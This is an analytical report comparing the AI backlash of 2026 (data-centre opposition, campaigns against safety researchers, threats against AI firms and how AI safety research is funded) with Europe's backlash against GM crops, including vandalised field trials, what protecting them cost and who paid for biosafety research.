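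It is harder to say whether data centres changed who won. In Michigan the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after making them a central issue, but his Republican opponent had also backed a one-year moratorium. In Pennsylvania, each candidate for governor ran advertisements accusing the other of liking data centres. When both candidates take the same position, the result is little evidence of whether the issue affected the vote, although their positions show what they thought voters wanted. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that "data centers don't have a partisan friend" and that he had seen no faster change in 15 years of polling the state.

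### How much voters care

Most voters have bigger worries than AI. Boudreau found that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, up from 7% the previous December, but 60% named the cost of living and 44% named jobs and the economy. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters on election day. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, which leaves at most around three in ten who chose any other issue, including AI (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

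Yet in the CBS exit polls, more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor. The gap is probably because people who must choose one top issue rarely choose data centres, but many will agree that they matter when asked about them specifically. Data centres are also obviously connected to the cost of living through electricity bills, so a candidate could talk about both at once.

The parties have not yet settled into opposing positions on AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. That could make public opinion easier to change, since many people have no party position to follow.

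### Europe, Britain and Asia

Europeans led the opposition to GM crops, but Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. In the survey that Dessewffy describes, Britons were almost as worried as Americans, but continental Europeans were not. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a larger comparison by Pew. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed. South Koreans were among the least worried, at 16%.

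A backlash involves organised opposition as well as attitudes, and the evidence of that opposition comes overwhelmingly from the United States. In the GM controversy, Europe turned against a technology that mostly American companies were trying to sell there, but those companies still had a friendly market at home. Many of the leading AI companies, by contrast, now face their strongest opposition in their home country.

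### Attacks on AI safety researchers

In September 2026 a separate campaign targeted the people who study AI's dangers. The clearest statement of its case is the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation campaigns against what it considers government-backed censorship of the internet, and it opposes proposals to place outside evaluators inside the companies that build the most capable AI models.

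The foundation argues that AI safety has become a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies pay for evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming results, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks. It says the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power. It also says that investors in AI companies support the institutions that assess those companies, and that the people who define the danger are the most likely to be officially appointed to judge it. It compares them to the researchers who studied online disinformation in the 2010s, whom it accuses of suppressing conservative opinions while claiming to be neutral.

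One of the foundation's main targets is METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The foundation calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator, and objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the American government. The foundation's most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI grant programme on involving the public in decisions about AI. In 2021 he had suggested that Facebook could delay Donald Trump's posts or send them for expert review, instead of banning him or simply restoring his account.

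Much of this criticism is guilt by association. A chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether her organisation measured a model correctly, and neither do Ovadya's suggestions to Facebook. The foundation also faults evaluators for being close to the companies or to the government, but few others could pay for the work.

The complaint about money is more serious. If people who profit from an AI company also fund the organisation that tests its models, the public has good reason to ask who checks the tests. Critics of GM food made a similar complaint about research that seed companies paid for. A conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong, but it makes outside checks more valuable. The complaint is therefore an argument for more independent evaluators with better access, although the foundation wants to keep evaluators from gaining power.

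There is little sign that this campaign reflects public opinion. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Data centres and evaluators are also separate political issues. A politician can please voters by opposing a data centre without having any view on evaluators, and another could attack evaluators while promising to protect people's electricity bills.

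### Which parts resemble Europe from 1996 to 1999?

The opposition to data centres looks most like the early GM backlash. In both cases, attitudes shifted within a few years, politicians of different parties followed, and practical complaints were mixed with resentment of large companies. Objectors also saw few benefits for themselves. American opinion has arguably moved faster. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 33 points in less than a year in Heatmap's polls, while opposition to GM food among all Europeans rose by four points in three years. The questions are very different, though, since it is easier to object to a building next door than to an ingredient.

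General attitudes to AI resemble the GM backlash less closely. Americans worry about AI but keep using it, and nothing like European supermarkets' boycott of GM food has happened. Attitudes to medical uses are one close parallel. Europeans made an exception for GM medicines, and in Annenberg's survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas where Americans expected AI to do more good than harm.

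The attacks on AI safety researchers have no real counterpart in the GM controversy. Individual scientists who reported dangers did get into trouble, such as Árpád Pusztai, who lost his post in 1998 after saying on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. But that dispute was about his own results, and the Royal Society later judged his experiments to be flawed. European campaigners mostly distrusted the experts who said that GM food was safe, so a government that wanted to calm them could promise more research into the risks. In the United States, the campaign against AI safety accuses researchers of exaggerating the danger to gain power. A government that took this view would see more safety research as part of the problem, even if most voters wanted it.

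## What do attacks and threats do to the cost and openness of research?

Most opponents of GM crops petitioned, boycotted and voted, but some destroyed the plants. By July 2010 Kuntz had listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the targets were field tests designed to assess safety, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), a notice from a non-profit that promotes crop biotechnology. Within weeks, activists also uprooted a trial of GM vines at Colmar in eastern France. *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (Cell Press, 2013) reports that more than 100 trials had been destroyed in Europe by 2010. That figure may be higher because it is not limited to public research in four countries.

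The most detailed count comes from Britain, where Sense About Science, an independent trust, gathered reports from the ten institutes that did most of the country's field research. Times Higher Education published the trust's preliminary findings in 2003. Between January 1999 and April 2003, the institutes reported 28 attacks on trials for basic plant research and another 52 on the government's field-scale evaluations, which tested the safety of GM crops. Almost two thirds of the reported attacks were therefore on safety trials.

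Neither source can show that activists sought out safety tests. Kuntz listed only public research, and much public research on GM crops was about safety. The British evaluations also covered many farms, which gave activists more plots to attack. But being a safety test clearly did little to protect a trial. Anyone who believed that pollen from any GM plot would contaminate the neighbourhood had as much reason to destroy a safety trial as a commercial one, and anyone who saw the government's evaluations as the last step before approval had an additional reason.

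The size of a trial seems to have mattered more than its purpose. The government's programme had enough fields to survive 52 attacks and publish results. The basic research trials were much smaller, and Tracey Brown, director of Sense About Science, said "a pair of garden shears" was enough to destroy one. In 90% of those cases the researchers wrote the work off, including a study of drought resistance for crops in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2008 a University of Leeds team had to abandon a trial in Yorkshire after vandals destroyed about 400 GM potato plants. Its leader, Howard Atkinson, said in Times Higher Education's *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (2008) that the work was publicly funded and that he was looking for a way to control a potato pest without pesticide.

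Attacks in Britain were already declining by the spring of 2003, with only two in the first months of that year. But there were also fewer trials to attack, so the decline is weak evidence that the activists had calmed down.

### What protection cost

A project's security overhead is how much it spends on protecting research for every euro it spends on the research itself. The best figures come from Switzerland, where voters had approved a moratorium on growing GM crops commercially but research was exempt. Between 2008 and 2010, scientists grew GM wheat at two Swiss sites to test whether it resisted mildew outdoors and whether it harmed other organisms. In *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*, Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011) found that for every euro spent on research, another 78 cents went to security, 31 cents to biosafety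 measures (keeping the GM wheat from spreading) and 17 cents to government supervision.

So each euro of research cost €2.26 in total. Out of a €1 million budget, about €442,000 would have gone on experiments, €345,000 on security, €137,000 on biosafety measures and €75,000 on supervision.

The 44% figure overstates the effect of the backlash. Bernauer and colleagues compared the trials with an imaginary country that had no GM regulation, a benchmark they admit is artificial. Even a relaxed public might want nets to stop birds carrying off GM seed. If one counts only security costs, about 56% of the money reached the research, which is still a poor rate. Some of the researchers worked for the institute that ran the trials and wanted the government to pay for a permanent protected site, so they had an interest in showing that costs were high. But they left out the damage from vandalism and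 several costs they could not measure reliably.

Most of the security spending was a response to one attack. At first the larger site, at Reckenholz near Zurich, had a single fence, video cameras, and a guard at night and on weekends. In June 2008 more than 30 masked activists threatened the researchers there and destroyed about 30% of the plants. The managers then put up two fences three metres apart, with barbed wire and a motion sensor, and hired a guard with a trained dog around the clock during the growing season. The GM wheat inside never covered more than 805 square metres, about the area of three tennis courts. The new measures worked. At the other site, which had the same protection, attackers twice tried to spray herbicide over the fences but did no damage.

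Setting up the experiment again would have cost about €183,000. After the attack, the Swiss government added roughly eight times that amount, €1.46 million, to the budget for security.

Costs were higher still at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute north of London. In 2012 its scientists planted wheat that gave off an alarm chemical meant to repel aphids, and protesters threatened to destroy it. The lead author, Toby Bruce, gave the figures in Farmers Weekly's *9 questions about the GM wheat trial answered*. The research cost £732,000, the fence cost £444,000, and further security cost £1,794,439. By those figures, Rothamsted spent about £3.06 on protection for every £1 of research, or £2.45 excluding the fence.

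However, later trials used the same fence, and the further security also protected other trials, so it is unfair to charge all of the spending to the aphid experiment. If half of it belonged to other work, the overhead would be about £1.53, still nearly twice the Swiss figure. An intruder did some damage in 2012, but Scientific American's *GM Wheat That Emits Pest Alarm Signals Fails in Field Trials* reports that the protests did not disrupt the research. The trial clearly showed that the wheat did not repel aphids in the field. A public funder paid for everything and could have spent the £2.2 million on other science.

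### How the attacks affected openness

Swiss law, like the law in many other countries, required researchers to publish the exact location of a GM trial. Bernauer and colleagues point out that this made trials easier to attack and so more expensive to guard. Keeping locations secret would have undermined a safety measure, because the Swiss researchers had to coordinate crop rotation with neighbouring farmers to keep GM and ordinary wheat far enough apart, and they could hardly do that without saying where the GM wheat was. Local people would also have lost their chance to object before planting. Attacks on published sites gave researchers a good reason to want less transparency, although a lack of transparency was one of the main complaints about GM food.

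Threats also discouraged scientists from speaking in public. Almost half of respondents to the British survey had received threats. Chris Leaver, the head of plant sciences at Oxford, took his number out of the telephone directory to stop abusive calls. Michael Wilson, who ran a horticultural research institute, once had to call the bomb squad to his home. He told Times Higher Education that he wondered whether speaking out was bad for his blood pressure. Institute directors were becoming doubtful about debating GM crops in the media because they felt it had made them targets.

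That was also a loss for the public, because the threats discouraged publicly funded researchers, among others. If those researchers stayed quiet, people would hear about GM crops mainly from companies and campaigners.

### The Swiss protected site

Bernauer and colleagues thought further trials in Switzerland were unlikely unless the country set up a protected site for research groups to share. Switzerland set one up at Reckenholz, with fences, an alarm system, surveillance and round-the-clock guards. Researchers who use the site do not pay for this security. The site's expected budget was €600,000 a year, according to Cell Press.

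Guarding a shared site is no cheaper than guarding one trial, so the saving depends on how many trials use the site. Security at the two earlier sites cost about €1.38 million over five seasons in total (three at one site and two at the other), or roughly €277,000 per site per season. The protected site had four trials in 2017, at a cost of €150,000 per trial. If the two budgets cover similar things, sharing cut the cost of protecting a trial by nearly half.

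Researchers have kept the site busy. Trials there began with mildew-resistant wheat in 2014, according to the log kept by Agroscope (2025), the Swiss government's agricultural research institute. Researchers have since tested potatoes, apple trees and barley, including Switzerland's first field trial of gene-edited barley in 2024. The authorities approved another potato trial in May 2026. Some of the work is biosafety research, such as a study that found no sign that a high-yielding GM wheat affected aphids differently from its unmodified parent.

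A single fenced field, though, lets researchers test a plant in only one soil and one climate. They could not have run anything like the British evaluations there, because those needed ordinary farms.

Trials in countries without such a site remain vulnerable to vandalism. In *How to eat an idea*, Napier (2025) reports that vandals had recently destroyed GM trials in Italy, which had very few of them. Napier works at Rothamsted and saw vandalism there in the late 1990s. He thinks fear of vandalism and researchers' own fear of failure have together probably kept many discoveries from reaching the field, and he recommends the Swiss site as a model.

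### Violence and threats over AI

Violence over AI has so far targeted people and their homes, and nobody is known to have destroyed an AI safety experiment. In early April 2026, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had recently approved a data centre in his district, woke to 13 gunshots at his house and found a note on his doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS" (jasmi.news, *AI populism's warning shots*, 2026).

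On 10 April someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later police detained a 20-year-old man who had reportedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Police said they had found a manifesto that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. Within days, two people allegedly shot at the door of Altman's home. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

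Ordinary employees have received threats too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July, describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April. He was carrying an envelope marked with an executive's name and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

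The only figure for the trend in threats comes from Liferaft, a firm that monitors the internet for corporate clients. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports Liferaft's finding that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and the total might still be small if it started low. The rise is consistent with police records.

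The firebombing could also hurt AI safety researchers in a way that has no GM parallel. Biosafety researchers were often victims of attacks on GM crops, and it would have made little sense to blame them. The firebombing suspect, however, had joined an online forum of Pause AI, a group that wants to halt AI development, and had written about the risk of human extinction, which many AI safety researchers also worry about. Most prominent people in AI safety condemned the firebombing, including some of Altman's harshest critics. But a week later Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, describing "doomers" as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". After another attack, a politician who wanted to discredit AI safety research could point to beliefs that the attacker and the researchers shared.

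### How the companies have responded

Companies have hired more guards and analysts. Nearly 40% of the main technology firms reported spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier, according to Il Post. That rise came before the attacks of April 2026, so the backlash against AI can't fully explain it.

AI companies also need security against spies. OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting people to protect them from foreign governments, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some of its staff had been complaining about poor security since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The same guard may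 stop both a spy and an angry protester, so we can't work out exactly how much of the cost of security is due to the backlash.

The most controversial response has been Anthropic's monitoring of activists. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect in September 2026 that the company was building an extensive system to track people who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence included a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, which listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. He also found a podcast in which an Anthropic security manager described a protest in a city an executive was visiting. Samdesk, a risk-detection firm, had warned the company about an hour ahead that the organisers had changed the time, and the security team moved the executive out of the way. Another member of the security staff said the goal was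 "predictive and preventative" management of threats.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behaviour and notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. It was already tracking several of the people whose behaviour it later reported to the police.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, which goes further than his evidence. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) notes that the advertisement does not treat every activist as a threat, and that nothing in the podcast shows that Anthropic investigated individual protesters or can predict who will commit a crime. Learning that a protest will start earlier than planned is ordinary security work. Listing activism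 next to terrorism is more worrying, because most activists are not dangerous and some will have legitimate criticisms of the company.

One case shows how hard the judgement can be. Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The company refused to give police the messages, citing its own policy. The man said he was joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), had some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it stayed silent and a crime followed. But he expects that as AI companies "become more hated" they will face more pressure to report people who should not be targets. If he is right, threats from a few people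 could make companies more suspicious of their peaceful critics.

### Which safety groups could afford protection?

A union leader put the pay of security guards in San Francisco at $22 an hour. At that rate, keeping one guard on duty day and night would cost about $193,000 a year in wages alone. The intelligence specialist in Anthropic's advertisement would earn between $180,000 and $230,000. A safety organisation that spent $2 million a year on research and paid for both would spend roughly 20 cents on security for every dollar of research. This is much less than the Swiss wheat trials' 78 cents, but the total, about $400,000 a year, would pay for one or two researchers.

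The companies that build the most capable models could easily afford such sums. Their safety teams share the company's security, but they also work for the employers that attackers are most likely to target. Government institutes can usually rely on the state for security. Small non-profits and university groups would struggle most, particularly if their staff are well known and they rent ordinary offices. Attackers have mostly ignored these groups so far. If that changed, the Swiss example suggests that funders should pay for shared, guarded offices before each group hires its own guards.

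### Why AI research is harder to disrupt

Activists who uproot a trial can destroy a year's work in minutes, because the researchers have to wait for the next growing season to start again. They may also need new seed, and the Swiss team had taken about 15 months to produce theirs. After the 2008 attack, some of the Swiss scientists decided not to repeat the lost year.

AI researchers can keep copies of their code, data and models in several places, and most of them, unlike people running a wheat trial, can work remotely. If someone set fire to their office, they could probably resume work within days. There was a mild test of this in September 2026, when security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay and Anthropic told its employees that it would be best to work from home.

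Some AI safety work is easier to disrupt. Outside testers may have to examine an unreleased model on a developer's premises, and they would lose time if the building closed. An attack that put a data centre out of action would be more serious, since the chips are expensive and slow to replace. A company left with too little computing power might keep serving its paying customers and postpone safety experiments. This is a guess, as no such attack has happened.

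The GM experience is a better guide to threats against people than to attacks on experiments. A researcher who is afraid for her family may change jobs or stop talking to journalists, even if her experiments are backed up.

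## Who would pay for AI safety research after a backlash?

While companies were cancelling GM projects, the European Commission was spending more on biosafety research. It gave about €70 million to 81 projects between 1985 and 2000, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*. The Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) describes another 50 projects, which received about €200 million between 2001 and 2010. Average spending rose from about €4 million a year to €20 million, not adjusted for inflation.

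The backlash probably explains part of this increase, since the Commission said it had launched many of the later projects mainly to address public concerns. But the Commission had been paying for such research since 1982, long before most Europeans had heard of GM crops, and the EU's total research budget was growing. Not all of the €200 million went to safety. The book lists 31 projects under environmental effects and food safety, ten under risk management and communication, and nine under fuels and industrial materials. Some of the environmental projects also developed crops. One team produced rice that resists a fungal disease and measured the risk of its genes spreading to weedy rice.

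In October 2001 the Commission announced that research on the GM plants marketed so far had shown no new risks to health or the environment "beyond the usual uncertainties of conventional plant breeding" (SeedQuest's *Launch of a European Round Table on GMO Safety*). In 2010 it similarly concluded, from more than 130 projects over 25 years, that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding.

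Much of this work might never have happened without public money. Marc Van Montagu, a pioneer of plant genetic engineering, admitted in the 2010 book that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to spend time or money on the environmental effects of GM crops.

The findings did little to change the politics. A week after the 2001 announcement, several governments again refused to lift the moratorium. Research commissioner Philippe Busquin complained that the lack of evidence of harm rarely reached the public debate (CORDIS's *EU round table dialogue aims to bridge GMO debate extremes*).

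Public money didn't replace what companies had stopped spending. In a 2011 survey, large developers put the average cost of bringing one new GM trait to market at $136 million. The European Commission's €200 million, spread over ten years, would have paid for about two traits.

### Who could still afford field trials?

The European Commission's review of field trials seems to show large companies taking over after the new directive. They filed about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from universities and research institutes fell from about half to 15%. The numbers behind those percentages are less dramatic:

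| Period | All notifications per year | Large companies | Universities and research institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 (average) | about 155 | about 100 | about 25 |
| 2003 | 56–69 | 20–24 | 28–35 |
| 2007 | 112 | almost 90 | about 17 |

These are approximate, because they come from multiplying rounded shares by yearly totals.

The year 2003 is a misleading starting point. Universities and institutes had half of the trials mainly because the moratorium was still keeping companies away. Some of the academic applications that year may also have been left over from 2002, when nobody filed anything under the new directive. Even if universities and institutes had kept filing about 30 notifications a year, the companies' return would have cut the academic share to about 24% by 2007.

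The mix of organisations had barely changed since the 1990s. Universities and institutes filed 16% of notifications between 1991 and 2001, almost the same share as in 2007. Lheureux and Menrad put large companies at 65% in that period, but their figures include a 13% share for "other actors", such as cooperatives, a category that the later figures don't have. Excluding that category, the large companies' share was about 75%.

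Still, the number of academic trials fell by almost half between 2003 and 2007. The Commission listed rising costs, vandalism and fading scientific interest as possible reasons, but could not say how much each mattered.

Lheureux and Menrad had predicted that small firms would stay away and that large ones would keep moving their trials abroad. Small firms did remain scarce, filing no more than about 5% of notifications in 2007. But large companies partly returned, mostly to test maize.

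Academic researchers held out better than companies at the worst point of the moratorium, probably because their funding didn't depend on selling seed. Grant-funded AI safety groups would probably do the same, provided their funders aren't short of money.

### What did approval cost?

Getting a GM crop approved for sale costs far more than most academic groups can pay. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collected 49 estimates of the cost of getting one trait approved in one market. The estimates averaged $7.8 million and ranged from $53,000, for insect-resistant cotton in China, to $14.8 million, for maize in the United States.

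Estimates of the cost of getting GM maize approved in the EU ran from about $6 million to $14.5 million, almost the same as in the United States. This is only weak evidence that the backlash did not make approval more expensive, because the estimates for both places come from a single 2007 study, which gave nearly the same range for seven other markets.

A company that wants to sell a crop worldwide needs several approvals. In the 2011 survey, regulation accounted for $35 million of the $136 million total cost, which covered permission to grow the crop in two countries and import it into at least five. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports a later survey in which the total had fallen to about $115 million, but the amount spent on regulation had risen to about $43 million (37.6%). The average time from discovery to market had grown from 13.1 years to 16.5. These figures come from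 the companies, which want lighter regulation.

Delay can do more damage than fees. Phillips and Williams describe a study of several GM crops in which quadrupling the direct cost of approval reduced the expected benefits by 1% to 7%. A three-year delay reduced them by 34% for rice and 93% for tomatoes. During the European moratorium, a large company with sales elsewhere could wait much longer than a small one.

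The European Commission later estimated that exempting a gene-edited plant from the full GM approval process would save its breeder €10 million to €11.2 million. This is more than twice the average grant in the Commission's 2001–2010 research programme. A university could get public money to study a GM crop's risks, but it would have struggled to bring a crop of its own to market. Van Montagu thought the burden of preparing applications would favour multinationals, even though the anti-GM movement had objected to corporate control of seed.

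AI safety researchers don't need anyone's approval to publish a new method, so they have no equivalent approval costs. Their main expenses are salaries and computing power.

### Who pays for AI safety research now?

Some of the money comes from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, which employ their own safety teams. They do not publish comparable figures for what these teams cost. Outside the companies, philanthropists pay for most of the work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026:

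| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The real totals are somewhat lower, because some funders give money to others on the list. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain. The foundation said in June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological and cyber attacks as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of these grants.

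Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a larger funder than all the others together. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment.

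Frontier developers give much less to outsiders. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million, which it now seems to be winding down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The biggest corporate gift on Manifund's list is computing power for British researchers, which the chipmaker Nvidia promised in October and valued at $250 million over five years.

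Apart from government AI institutes, public programmes are small too. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related problems.

### How much of the money comes from AI?

The OpenAI Foundation's money clearly depends on the AI industry, since the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. That money makes up about 13% of the total funding expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving provides more than half, and The Next Web reports that Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna made from Facebook. That fortune also has some connection to AI, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.

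Several other funders have ties to AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic among the investors. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt's foundation also pays for AI safety research. Including every funder with such a tie raises the share to more than three quarters of the 2026 total. But a funder with ties to AI companies does not necessarily depend on them, and most of these people were rich before they invested in AI.

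The share of money that comes from AI could soon be much larger. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes similar intentions among the staff. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, or when. Pledges also sometimes go unfulfilled. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced that it was giving AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened.

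### If AI companies lost money

The GM record best supports the idea that a backlash could reduce research by hurting commercial prospects, as it did for the seed companies. Safety research inside a frontier AI developer is similarly vulnerable because the company funds it from sales and investment. A developer that lost customers or investors could decide to employ fewer safety researchers.

AI companies have products that hundreds of millions of people use, whereas seed companies had almost nothing to sell to European farmers. A developer under public attack still needs to test its models, and might test them more carefully to avoid a scandal. Funding would fall most for research with no immediate use in a product, such as work on how to control much more capable systems.

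The effect on philanthropy would depend on the value of AI companies' shares. The Next Web argues that a fall in these shares would shrink the budget for checking AI just when checking mattered most. It is right about the budget, but whether checking would matter most then depends on why the shares fell. If a backlash slowed AI development, researchers would have more time and some of their work would be less urgent, but outside checks would matter more if it only made developers poorer and more desperate for revenue.

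Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in 2026, even as opposition to data centres spread across the United States. Even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing this year, the expected total would be about $1.6 billion, nearly three times the 2025 figure. A collapse in AI shares would therefore hurt expected funding more than existing funding.

Some researchers remember a similar collapse in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and brought down the Future Fund, a foundation that depended on its money. Some grantees had to return what they had received. Transformer quotes one observer who points out that nobody could reclaim donations from shares that Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately. But Transformer also reports that buyers struggle to find employees willing to sell. Until employees sell their shares, a crash could still shrink the donations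 they have pledged.

Groups with multi-year grants would have time to adjust if funding fell in 2027. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Coefficient Giving also says that its own shortage of staff limits its work more than a shortage of money does. A moderate fall in funding might therefore slow the field's growth without forcing many groups to close.

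### If voters demanded public research

European governments faced an angry public, and the European Commission's annual spending on GM safety research rose about fivefold. This is the best reason to think a backlash could help AI safety research, especially since the money went to independent scientists.

The amounts were modest, though. The EU's €20 million a year is a little over 1% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A government that responded to AI on the same scale would add little to the total, although it could considerably help universities that get little from philanthropists.

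There is little evidence yet that anger about AI leads to research funding. Politicians can satisfy opponents of data centres by delaying construction, without spending money on research. AI Forge and the Alignment Project show that governments are willing to pay for some safety research, but officials could have started both without public pressure. If the US government accepted the claim that safety researchers exaggerate the danger, it might even cut its existing funding for their work.

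Governments that fund safety research to calm voters may lose interest if the results do not calm them, a risk GM researchers knew well. But the European Commission kept funding GM safety research for two decades, which suggests that it had other reasons too.

### If donors avoided the subject, or wanted to be part of it

Philanthropists played little part in European GM research, so the history is a poor guide to how they might behave. The closest evidence comes from gene editing, where the European Commission noted in its 2023 impact assessment that researchers blamed legal uncertainty for discouraging both public and private funders. One survey suggested that research and development had fallen by 33% to 40% after the 2018 court ruling. But these funders mainly worried about whether anyone could use the results, and had less reason to worry about their reputations.

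AI safety donors have started to protect their reputations, mostly by limiting their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work might affect. These policies partly answer the complaint that people who profit from AI also pay for the institutions that assess it. But if every safety group refused money earned from AI, the field would lose much of the growth it is now planning for.

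Some donors are also wary of AI's angriest critics. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. In the fund's 2026 round, some applicants received nothing even though its evaluators had recommended them. Political caution may be one reason, but the company also described the process as confused. It has since set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on disputed grants.

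Other donors want to do more. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and his sister Lisa, who manages the fund, called for "more independent capital". But Beckers has supported AI safety groups since 2023, so he is not a new donor. The July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that AI's growing prominence had brought in few new donors, and that most of the large funders had been involved for years. Public concern about AI was already high by then, so concern alone does not seem to attract much money.

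A donor drawn in by the backlash might also prefer campaigning to research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI, has paused its fellowships for doctoral students while it reassesses them. Its only open grant programme pays people to make online content about AI safety, with priority for subjects such as the industry's "race-to-replace" and the loss of human control. The institute has not said that one decision led to the other. But a donor who wants to influence voters soon would probably rather fund popular videos than doctoral research.

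## Would experts leave, and would governments keep enough of their own?

In 2003, Times Higher Education reported that British plant scientists were leaving the country to work in peace. Cambridge's plant science department was losing three people, two of them to Australia. Mark Tester, the university's head of plant science, was going to the Waite Institute in Adelaide for a safer environment and better funding. He also blamed the departure of seed companies: "Industry has left in droves and that reduces the options for researchers and students."

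Stories like this are the main evidence that the GM controversy drove scientists out of Europe, but they are weak evidence. University departments lose people every year. Only one of Tester's reasons concerned attacks, and better funding might have tempted him anyway. The article did not explain why his two colleagues were leaving. It also reported that many researchers saw no future in Britain, but this claim came from research institutes that had recently suffered dozens of attacks.

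Showing that scientists fled would require comparing how many plant scientists left Europe each year before and after 1998 with the same figures for a group such as medical biologists, whose work the public liked. Data on student numbers and changes of field would also help. The main studies of the period include none of these figures. The European Commission's survey covered cancelled projects, and its database recorded field trials but not what happened to the people who ran them.

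When it announced its survey results in Times Higher Education, the Commission said that large companies had moved research abroad, and Busquin complained that scepticism was "scaring European biotech companies and research centres away". But a company can move a laboratory without moving its staff, who may find other work nearby.

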